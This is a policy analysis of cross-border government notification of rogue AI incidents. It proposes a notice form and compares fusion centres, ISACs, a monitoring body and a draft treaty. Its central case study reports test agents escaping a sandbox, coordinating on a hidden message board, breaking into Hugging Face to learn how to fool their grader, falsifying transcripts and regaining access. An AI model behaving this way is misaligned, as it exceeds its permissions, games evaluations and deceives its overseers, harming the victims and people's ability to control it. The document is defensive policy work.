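The IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) is closer to what a warning needs. The state responsible must "forthwith" tell countries that may be affected the accident's nature, time and exact location. It must then "promptly" send whatever information could help them limit the consequences. Article 5 lists this information but requires only what is "then available" to the sender. A state can therefore send an incomplete notice without breaking the rules, and has no excuse to wait until the notice is complete.

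The table combines the two lists into a form for AI notices.

| Field | What the sender writes | OECD framework | 1986 Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and place | When the event began and when someone noticed it; countries of the victim, the operator and the computers | Date and country, both optional | Time and exact location |
| What was observed | Events and harm so far, without theories | Description, severity and type of harm | Nature of the accident |
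| System and developer | Model, version and operator, or "unknown" | Optional | Facility or activity involved |
| Cause | Human instruction, fault or the agent's own course, if known | The AI system's role in the incident | "Assumed or established" cause |
| Access and resources | Accounts, credentials, computers and money; whether model weights have left the developer | No criterion | Loosely, the characteristics of the release |
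| Spread | Other victims and systems within reach | No criterion | Foreseeable development of the accident |
| Containment | What has stopped, who stopped it and what may still be running | Actions taken, optional | Protective measures off site |
| Indicators | Traces that the receiver can search for | Supporting material | Results of environmental monitoring |
| Confidence | A separate rating for each main claim | No criterion | No separate item |
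| Help wanted | A specific request, with a time limit | No criterion | No item |
| Limits on sharing | Who else may see the notice | No criterion | Free use unless the sender gives the information in confidence |
| Contact | A person or office that can answer questions | Details of the person reporting | A contact point available at all times |

Some items in a nuclear notice have no AI counterpart. The convention calls for current and forecast weather and water conditions, because wind and rivers carry radioactive material. It also calls for the material's chemical form and the effective height of its release. A neighbouring country can use these data to estimate where and when the material will arrive. No comparable forecast exists for an AI agent, whose next move may depend on which passwords it finds. The nearest substitute is a list of the accounts and systems the agent can already reach.

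The convention also depends on the sender knowing the source. A damaged reactor has a known location and operator, and the duty to notify falls on the state with jurisdiction over it. A rogue AI system's victim and developer may be in different countries, so the sender must be able to leave the developer field empty. A blank could mean "we do not know", "we have not checked" or "we know but cannot tell you", so the form should also let the sender indicate which.

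Several fields are new because software agents can do things that radiation cannot. Officials need to know what access an agent holds, whether copies of it exist and whether anyone has shown that they can shut it down. They also need to know whether the agent could have altered the evidence, including the logs on which the notice relies.

### First alert, technical follow-up and closing account

Nobody can fill in the whole form on the first day, so a sender would do better to issue it in stages. Under the convention, the sender first gives a short notification, then provides the Article 5 data, and adds updates "at appropriate intervals" until the emergency ends. An affected state can ask further questions, and the sender must answer promptly as far as is reasonably practicable.

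For AI, the first alert should go out within hours and could fit on one page. It would give the time, the place, what someone observed, whether the activity is continuing, what the receiver should check, and whom to call. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) similarly recommends that, where rapid reporting would interfere with containing an incident, companies be required to send only a simple notice at first and a fuller report once they have resolved the problem or when officials ask for it.

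Over the next few days, the technical follow-up would identify the model if possible, correct the first alert and supply indicators. The closing account would explain why the event happened and whether the remedy works. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an agent's misconduct could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. A full investigation would cover the safeguards in place, whether the agents colluded or deceived people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Foreign governments can wait for most of those answers, but they need to know sooner which addresses to search for.

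Security teams already have standard formats for sending such lists. In the most widely used, Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), an indicator is a short block of structured text that contains a pattern to look for, such as a domain name or a file's digital fingerprint, and the time from which it is valid. The sender can add a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a label limiting who may see the indicator. A companion protocol called TAXII lets one organisation's computers collect indicators from another's automatically. The receiver's software can then search millions of log entries for the patterns without anyone retyping them.

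STIX also handles corrections well. Every item has its own identifier and a record of when the sender last changed it, and the sender can revoke an item that turns out to be wrong. After a false alarm, the receiver could then find and remove every block it had based on the mistaken indicator. But STIX 2.1, the current version, has no standard item for an AI model, its operator or its level of autonomy. Governments could agree on an extension, or put those details in the written notice and use STIX only for technical traces.

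A government that receives a notice also needs the means to analyse it. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's commands, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A government that expects to receive notices should have a suitable model ready.

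### How the agents got from a test to Hugging Face

The agents came from a set of OpenAI tests called ExploitGym, which measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI explains in a technical report published in August that it ran the tests without the safeguards used in its products, to measure the models' full abilities. It intended the test environment to have no open internet access. Agents could get software packages only through a shared internal service.

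Agents had already misused that service. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on it, and some used it to reach the internet. One internal team saw part of this activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious behaviour, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The service crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

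OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and added new restrictions. On 6 July it told JFrog, which develops the software, about the flaw. It resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. The events up to 5 July look like a near miss, and the published accounts do not mention any warning to a government about them.

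Once online, agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tests. They got in by using login credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands in 41 of the worker processes on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It took them less than 13 hours to go from running code in one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

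Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its AI-assisted monitoring connected several weak signals. Its staff removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests its response was slower than it wanted.

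On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack and that the company had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model was involved. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised a new alert on 19 July, when agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. Nothing yet connected this activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service. From these matches, the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same event.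 OpenAI made the event public on 21 July.

According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the hacking only after the FBI had been notified. OpenAI (2026) initially wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August timeline largely reconciles these accounts. OpenAI's staff detected misconduct by agents, but the alert that led them to Hugging Face concerned a later, separate attack. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what the earlier agents had done.

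STIX can carry all three matching details, although a sender would share a fingerprint of a stolen credential instead of the credential itself. If Hugging Face had sent these details to the major AI developers on 16 July, OpenAI could have recognised the address of its own service up to four days sooner. This assumes Hugging Face had found the address by then, which the published accounts do not establish.

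### The notice on the first day and six weeks later

Both notices in the table below are reconstructions, and no government is known to have sent either. They are written as if from the US government, which knows of Hugging Face's report to law enforcement, to the government of another country where people use the platform. The facts in the 16 July notice come from Hugging Face's disclosure of that day. Those in the later notice come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. The confidence ratings, requests for help and limits on sharing are invented.

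| Field | Reconstruction: 16 July 2026 | Reconstruction: after METR's findings, 26 August 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and place | Intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems, mostly over a weekend and detected this week. Origin unknown. | Agents left OpenAI's test environment from 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. | Origin and dates added |
| What was observed | An autonomous agent system took many thousands of actions. The log contains more than 17,000 events. | About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. | Number of agents added |
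| System and developer | Unknown. | OpenAI. An internal research model did most of it; GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. | Filled in |
| Cause | Unknown. A person may be directing the agents. | Agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI did not intend the attack. | Filled in, then corrected |
| Access and resources | Some internal datasets and several credentials. Effect on customers and partners not yet known. | Administrator-level access to a cluster, production credentials, four private code repositories and some users' private data. | Wider than first stated |
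| Spread | Several internal clusters. Other victims unknown. No sign of tampering with public models. | Agents also used accounts on four other services. No reported transfer of model weights. | Other services added |
| Containment | Hugging Face has removed the intruder. The agents may still be running elsewhere. | OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July. It shut down the last known version of the research model on 29 July. | Main doubt resolved |
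| Indicators | Technical traces from Hugging Face's logs, sent separately. | The same, plus the outside storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service. | Extended |
| Confidence | High that agents carried out an intrusion. No judgement on who is responsible. | High on the developer. Moderate on motive and the number of agents. | Rated again for each claim |
| Help wanted | Search for the indicators today. Ask AI companies in your country to check their logs. | Ask developers whether their agents can communicate through shared tools. Install the software vendor's fixes. | From search to prevention |
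| Limits on sharing | Only authorities and companies that need to search. | None for published findings. Ask before passing on unpublished logs. | Loosened |
| Contact | National contact point, open 24 hours; reference number. | The same. | Nothing |

Some gaps in the first notice took much longer to fill than others. The two companies identified the developer four days after Hugging Face's announcement, and the public learned who it was a day later. OpenAI disclosed publicly after 12 days that agents had used accounts on other services, and after 41 days METR published an estimate of how many agents took part. The first notice would still have been useful, because the receiver could have searched for the indicators without any of this information.

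Hugging Face was careful about what it did not know, but it suggested only two possibilities: the attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or had used an open model without restrictions. The models actually belonged to a developer that had reduced their safeguards for a test. A form with only those two options would have pushed officials towards a wrong answer. The system and cause fields should therefore always allow free text, and officials shouldn't treat an early list of explanations as complete.

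The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. Many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they believed that the automated scorer would also check *how* they had obtained an answer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR understands that OpenAI had not put such a check in place.

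This correction affects what a government should expect from similar agents. An agent seeking only an answer may stop once it has one, but an agent trying to defeat the grading process also has a reason to target the grader's systems and its own records. The agents researched ways to falsify transcripts of their work, and METR found falsified passages, all small in scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. METR's earlier catalogue had recorded no agent that effectively erased evidence from its logs. A notice that relies on an agent's own transcript should now state whether investigators compared it with records the agent could not reach.

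Some of METR's findings deserve only moderate confidence, for reasons it gives itself. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not read it all, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, but METR reports that, with some exceptions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The researchers did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's planned remedies.

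The second notice is a technical follow-up, not yet a closing account. METR's work did not cover whether OpenAI's remedies would prevent a repeat, and in October the EU's AI Office was still asking the company for information. Deciding when an AI incident is over can also be hard. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code left by agents in the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access. A closing account should list any such leftovers and confirm that someone has removed them.

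### How details drifted in other summaries

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects incidents from news reports, has an entry on the break-in that shows its fields in use. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), which is AI-generated and dated 21 July, records economic and reputational harm to business and says that no customer data was stolen. OpenAI's August report describes agents downloading a private file from a Hugging Face user's account, so a receiver who had relied on that claim would have needed a correction.

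The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), added to the monitor a week later, also lists harm to human or fundamental rights, without explaining why. It names the AI system as ChatGPT and describes breaches of four other platforms. According to OpenAI, agents used one account on each of four services but did not compromise the platforms themselves, and in two of those accounts they only read data. A government that received the summary as a notice might have warned four companies of platform breaches that, as far as is known, did not happen.

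Reports disagreed even on the number of attackers. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* described two autonomous agents, apparently because two models were involved. METR counted about 700 agents in the attack, which is possible because many copies of a model can run at once. The form should therefore record the number of models separately from the number of running agents. Each update should also show whether a changed entry reflects new facts, a correction or just a different label.

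Industry bodies circulated their own notices. On 24 July OT-ISAC, through which operators of industrial control systems share security information, sent its members *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The heading marked it as informational and global in scope, with no confirmed relevance to industrial equipment, and listed its applicability to members as conditional, for example on whether they used Hugging Face. Governments could also include a line explaining why the event might concern a particular receiver, which would help a small national team decide whether to read the rest that night or in the morning.

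### No known notice between governments

Hugging Face informed law enforcement about the break-in, and OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, as Euractiv noted in September. There is no public evidence that any government notified another, though one may have done so confidentially.

There are also ordinary reasons why officials might not have sent a notice. Both companies are based in the United States, so American authorities could question the victim and the developer without foreign help. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week by the time anyone knew that the agents belonged to OpenAI. The EU heard from the company directly. But none of this was known on 16 July, when the agents could still have been running on computers in any country.

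Governments cannot rely on companies to report incidents directly either. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had not told the AI Office about a separate incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised forum. If the site's owner was in Europe, the authorities there may have had to learn from journalists or the owner that an American company's agents had taken over the site.

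Without official notices, governments and their advisers have to rely on public accounts. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, cites the incident as a reason for China and the United States to set up emergency contact points for AI. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that an open-source Chinese model helped to contain the agent. Hugging Face says the model analysed the logs. The difference is small, but in a real emergency it could lead a government to think it already had a tool for stopping the agents.

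## Sharing with allies and through a common body

Allies already share intelligence about hackers and weapons, so they seem the natural governments to notify first about a rogue AI system. In 2026 allied governments announced several AI agreements that relate to information sharing. Most cover either the routine exchange of test results, indicators and detection methods or requests to companies. None is known to require one government to notify another about a particular incident. Researchers have proposed stronger arrangements, ranging from a centre inside the US government to a treaty with inspectors.

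### What allies have agreed

The most technical arrangement links the government bodies that test advanced AI models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Its members have tested AI agents together, and in February 2026 they published their points of agreement on automated testing.

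Joint testing is a routine exchange of information, and it would make warnings easier to understand. The same model can produce different results under different tests, so a notice that a model "can copy itself" is more useful if the receiver knows how the sender tested it. But joint tests do not give the institutes a channel for urgently reporting an escaped agent.

The institutes may also lack the information. Bollinger and colleagues point out that companies let the UK's institute test models before release voluntarily. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge. The standards agency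 that houses the network's American member has only a consultative role. If the lead agencies discovered dangerous behaviour during those 30 days, the network might never hear of it.

The UK and Canada use the clearest language on sharing. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, commits them to "enhance information-sharing arrangements, including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The two governments also plan "regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities, emerging risks, evaluation methodologies and best practice", but are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. These commitments are to routine exchange. A notice that a rogue AI had been detected could be sent through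 the Five Eyes channels, which already carry secret material, but the announcement sets no threshold or deadline for sending one. "Sensitive reporting" may also mean intelligence reports, not accounts of AI incidents.

The Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies made a rare joint statement on AI on 22 June 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, reports that they told business leaders "We must act before and be prepared to adapt and withstand evolving threats." They advised organisations to limit outside connections, install security fixes faster, deal with outdated systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse their response to a breach. Some of this would help against a rogue agent, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face used exposed login credentials. But the statement doesn't cover notices or routine exchange between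 governments.

Incident sharing was also a topic at the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, but Tanner and colleagues mention no resulting mechanism. A month earlier, G7 officials had updated the Hiroshima AI Process, a framework under which companies describe how they manage AI risks, yet the leaders left it out of their texts. On this evidence, the G7's work in 2026 covers neither notices nor routine exchange.

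Governments and companies both signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, issued on 9 November 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway among the signatories, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks".

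Scott (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the companies promised to permit some independent testing, provide early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The stated purpose is "to prevent cascading systemic risks and to formulate collective responses to emerging threats". The early warnings would come from companies, so they are closer to reports than to notices. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said participants in talks in Paris had backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but that support is still far from a working procedure for duty officers.

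The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call when it appeared, and Scott writes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power.

| Arrangement | Governments involved | What they agreed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the EU | Joint tests and common testing methods | Routine exchange |
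| UK-Canada partnership, October 2026 | Two | Regular exchanges and better use of Five Eyes channels | Routine exchange; could carry notices |
| Five Eyes statement, June 2026 | Five | Security advice to organisations | Neither |
| G7 summit, June 2026 | Seven, plus invited partners | Discussion of incident sharing | Neither |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six at launch | Early warnings, testing and shutdown by companies | Neither; closest to company reports |

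### How many countries are ready to notify others

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, convened Chinese and foreign experts to assess how prepared 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. They found that fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had "relatively stable arrangements" for notifying others of AI risks across borders, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. More than half had such arrangements for taking part in international bodies and setting standards. About a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so many governments might have little information to pass on even if they had a channel for sharing it.

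The assessors searched public records up to 31 August 2026 for four things:

- membership of an international or regional network of computer emergency response teams
- an information-sharing arrangement with another country that explicitly covers AI
- a warning or guidance on AI issued jointly with a foreign institution since 2024
- participation since 2024 in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario

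Countries received only a low grade for belonging to a network. To count as having stable arrangements, a country needed the exercise and either the sharing arrangement or the joint publication.

This standard is looser than the phrase "cross-border notification" suggests. The Five Eyes statement would apparently count as joint guidance, although it contained only general advice. A country could therefore qualify with that statement and one exercise, without any agreed way to tell another government about an escaped agent. The figure could also be too low, because the assessors could not see confidential channels between intelligence agencies. They acknowledge that arrangements may exist where they found no evidence. They chose the 24 countries partly because public information was available, and they warn against extending the results to others. The sample includes Canada but not Chile,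 Finland or Malaysia, the other countries in the invented hospital case.

The report suggests specialist contact points in each country, agreed criteria for escalating an incident, deadlines for responding, and common fields for incident reports. It also suggests that governments agree on which information is confidential and which is public. None of the allied agreements is known to contain all of these measures.

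### Centres that join governments and companies

Much of the American debate concerns an earlier step, getting officials and AI developers to pool what they know. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre to do this, an office that combines information that separate bodies would otherwise hold.

Hersman's main example is a dispute in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to take down two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company argued that the government had overreacted to a narrow way around the safeguards, and it restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went, without a shared set of facts. The next dispute could be harder if it concerns biological risks. Cybersecurity has established ways to share information, but Hersman sees no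 such mechanism between government and industry for biological risks, and the most useful information about who might misuse a model is highly classified.

The proposal, published on 15 July 2026, is mainly about hostile people and states misusing AI. But the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company disclosed the next day, shows how a fusion centre could also help with rogue systems. Hugging Face had traces of the intruder, and OpenAI had records of its own agents' misconduct. A centre that received both might have matched them before the companies did on 20 July.

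Other governments would benefit only indirectly, because the centre would serve the United States and its companies. It could even delay notices to other governments if staff had to remove classified material first. If the US government builds such a centre, its staff should write a version of each notice for foreign governments at the same time as the internal one. Hersman notes that several think tanks have made related proposals, including a "federal fusion point for AI risk information" from IAPS.

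In an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, companies in an industry send details of attacks to a small central staff, who check them and warn the other members. OT-ISAC, which circulated a notice about the Hugging Face break-in, does this for industrial control systems. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security.

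Experts seem to favour the general idea. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements in AI security. Building "dedicated, trusted systems" for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and lessons came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The ranking concerns AI security broadly, so it does not show that an ISAC would be good at finding rogue systems.

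An ISAC that admitted foreign companies could share indicators across borders without waiting for diplomats. A Finnish hosting company that was a member might receive the address of a suspicious server within minutes. But companies would decide what to contribute, and a developer might not want competitors to learn that its agent had escaped. Membership would also have to extend well beyond AI developers, because the Chilean hospital would not think of itself as part of the AI industry. A related American body has a narrower task. Tanner and colleagues report that the June executive order tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, with voluntary coordination on finding and fixing software flaws.

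### A monitoring body outside any one government

Bollinger and colleagues propose a permanent international body to look for signs that AI systems are slipping out of human control. Its staff would continuously track what capable agents are doing and alert governments and others while there was still time to intervene. They would also study contained failures, such as the Amazon outage of December 2025, for early evidence of more serious ones. The body would not regulate companies, respond to incidents or belong to a national security service.

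The body would be federated, with contributors in many places doing much of the work under shared standards. Governments, safety institutes, universities, civil society groups and individual analysts could take part. Bollinger and colleagues compare it to the IAEA's system for collecting open-source information, which complements the agency's nuclear safeguards, and to disease surveillance networks that combine signals from many local observers. A government with no frontier AI developer in its territory could contribute by tracking chip purchases or suspicious servers there.

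Open-source investigations usually take hours, days or weeks, which is slow when the target is software. Bollinger and colleagues therefore propose that AI models sort the incoming material and that human analysts check what the models flag and decide what to escalate.

The body's greatest weakness is that it could not compel anyone to hand over developers' logs or inference providers' records. Bollinger and colleagues hope that safety institutes could help it get this material, but the institutes themselves depend on companies to share information voluntarily, and would then have to be willing and able to pass it on.

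A common body would also attract attackers. Spies might want its files, and an AI system that tried to preserve itself might treat the monitors as a threat. Bollinger and colleagues propose publishing general methods but restricting detailed detection signatures to trusted practitioners. The restriction conflicts with their wish for open participation, and they concede that there is no clean solution. The body would probably need an inner group of vetted analysts, so its members would not all be equal.

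The body is estimated to cost about $50 million over its first two to three years. Most of the money would come from philanthropic foundations, because the body has to be independent of the companies it watches and of governments that might prefer it to watch only their rivals. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that foundations answer to no electorate, can withdraw quickly, and, in this field, are concentrated in the United States and the United Kingdom. They recommend limiting the share that any one donor or region can provide and taking some government money through multilateral bodies. They would accept computing power from AI companies only under agreements that prevent the companies from gaining influence in return.

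### A treaty with reporting channels and inspections

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and monitor every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. The treaty's information rules are designed mainly to catch cheating, but governments could use many of the same arrangements to warn one another about a rogue system.

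An Information Consolidation division would receive whatever intelligence member states chose to provide and run "secure, confidential, and, optionally anonymous reporting channels". Employees, contractors, suppliers and officials could use these channels to report hidden chips, banned training or other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Member states would have to protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum, and no one could use confidentiality agreements to silence them. A system that relies on notices from governments can miss an incident that a government wants to keep quiet. With these channels, a worker who knew of an escaped agent could tell an international body directly.

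Any member could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, would have to approve it by consensus. The host country would then have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. A government concerned about another's conduct could also ask for an explanation. The other government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. This procedure is borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows twice as long for an answer.

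These deadlines suit a hidden data centre better than an escaped agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spread across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours, and searching vehicles can't stop software from leaving over a network. The limit on unmonitored chips may also be too high to catch rogue copies. A frontier-capable system may need only eight to sixteen GPUs, and if those were H100s, a rogue copy could run on a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring.

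The consensus rule would let either the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

Confidentiality is another problem. The treaty's technical body would have to give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered. Yet the drafters also cite the "third party rule" of intelligence alliances, under which the receiver cannot pass information on without the sender's permission. A French agency that knew its material would reach both Washington and Beijing might withhold its best evidence. An anonymous source in either country would also have good reason to worry, although the draft forbids revealing whistleblowers' identities unless strictly necessary.

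Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not currently have the political will for such a treaty, and that verification could leak sensitive information. But governments could adopt the treaty's confidential channels and 36-hour deadline for acknowledgement without agreeing to halt anything.

### What each proposal gives up

The table compares the proposals as ways to warn governments about rogue systems. The monitoring body's cost is an estimate by Bollinger and colleagues, and the other costs are rough judgements.

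| Proposal | Membership | Access to secret data | Speed | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion centre | US government and frontier developers | High, for people with security clearance | Fast at home, slower abroad | Low; close to both state and industry | Moderate: cleared staff and secure premises |
| ISAC for AI | Companies, with links to government | Whatever companies volunteer; little classified material | Fast for technical indicators | Some distance from government, little from industry | Low |
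| Monitoring body | Governments, institutes, researchers and individuals in any country | Low, unless institutes pass data on | Continuous for public data; slower to confirm | High, if no donor dominates | About $50 million over two to three years |
| Draft treaty | Ideally all states, led by the United States and China | High, through intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers | 24 hours for access to a site; up to five days for an explanation | Low in relation to the two leading states | Very high, because it includes a halt to development |

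Independence and access to secrets seem hard to combine. Intelligence agencies and companies share secrets most readily with bodies they trust or control, and outsiders have less reason to believe what those bodies publish. A fusion centre might know exactly which American model had escaped, but a Malaysian official could suspect that its warning left out something embarrassing. The monitoring body would be free to publish what it knew, but it might know only that several servers were behaving strangely.

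This is a good reason to build more than one. The monitoring body's analysts could check a government's public claims against domain records and other open sources, an ISAC could distribute the indicators, and governments could handle requests to seize machines, all without needing each other's secrets.

### A small trusted group or wide membership

The main reasons to start with a few allies are trust and speed. The Five Eyes countries already have secure communications and long experience of protecting one another's sources. Agreement is also easier among five governments than among 50. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of how safety institutes could contribute to standards, in which smaller formats were the most responsive and had the most expertise, while larger ones had more legitimacy.

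A small group could also see a large part of the world's AI hardware. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. If a rogue system needed a supercomputer, American officials and companies would usually be in the best position to find it.

Every additional member also increases the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each government has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a shared secret in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* members is then 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 10 per cent for five members, 45 per cent for 30 and 98 per cent for the 193 members of the United Nations. Real governments differ, but this growing risk is why agencies do not want to send raw logs or details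 of their sources to every member.

The first argument for wide membership is that a copy can run on a few rented servers in a country that has never built a frontier model. In the hospital case, Malaysia has no frontier developer, but only Malaysian authorities can lawfully order the machines there to be switched off. An agent that can choose where to rent computers could also avoid a small group's member countries, because their names are public.

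Countries outside the group may also be the first victims, as Chile is. If they have no one to report to, the allies lose the earliest evidence. Scher and colleagues encourage treaty members to look for dangerous AI activity in countries that have not joined, but surveillance is a poor substitute for a contact there who can visit the hosting company the same day.

A common body becomes more useful as membership grows. If every pair of countries needed its own communication line, *n* countries would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines, or 10 for five countries and 18,528 for 193. If each country had one line to the common body instead, 193 countries would need only 193 lines. The body would need staff on duty day and night, and members would have to trust it to forward a warning about a powerful state.

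No existing forum is ready to do this. All 193 UN member states were invited to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, but some participants in a later discussion described it to Tanner and colleagues as abstract, and its current mandate allows only one more session. The same month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. The chair of the accompanying conference called for early-warning and emergency-response systems and international crisis-management mechanisms. If American allies share through one set of bodies and China's partners through another, an agent that moved between the two groups of countries could leave each group with only part of the evidence. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up would then have to connect the two groups.

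Many countries would also need help before they could benefit much from membership, because a notice is of little use to a government without analysts who can search network records for the indicators. In consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. For rogue systems these aims largely coincide, because training a small national response team removes a place where a copy could run unnoticed.

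The better arrangement is probably a small group inside a large one. Every government would have a contact point and receive the few facts it needs to act, such as server addresses and dates, along with any request to preserve records. A smaller group could also share logs, intelligence sources and unconfirmed suspicions. The smaller group would still decide what others hear, so it should agree in advance that any country where a suspected copy is running will receive at least the basic facts.

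### Practising before an incident

Safety institutes learn what an agent can do by testing it together, while officials learn from joint exercises whether their own telephone numbers, legal powers and procedures work. The World Internet Conference's report points to public health as a model. In April 2026 the WHO ran Polaris II, a multinational simulation of a major disease outbreak that tested how information, staff and decisions moved between countries.

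Simulations also suggest that governments should not rely on goodwill appearing during a crisis. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about competition to develop advanced AI. Cooperation was consistently necessary for a good outcome but hard to achieve, and players who had taken early steps on safety could become complacent. This is modest evidence, because people playing roles may not behave as real ministers would, but it supports repeating exercises instead of holding just one.

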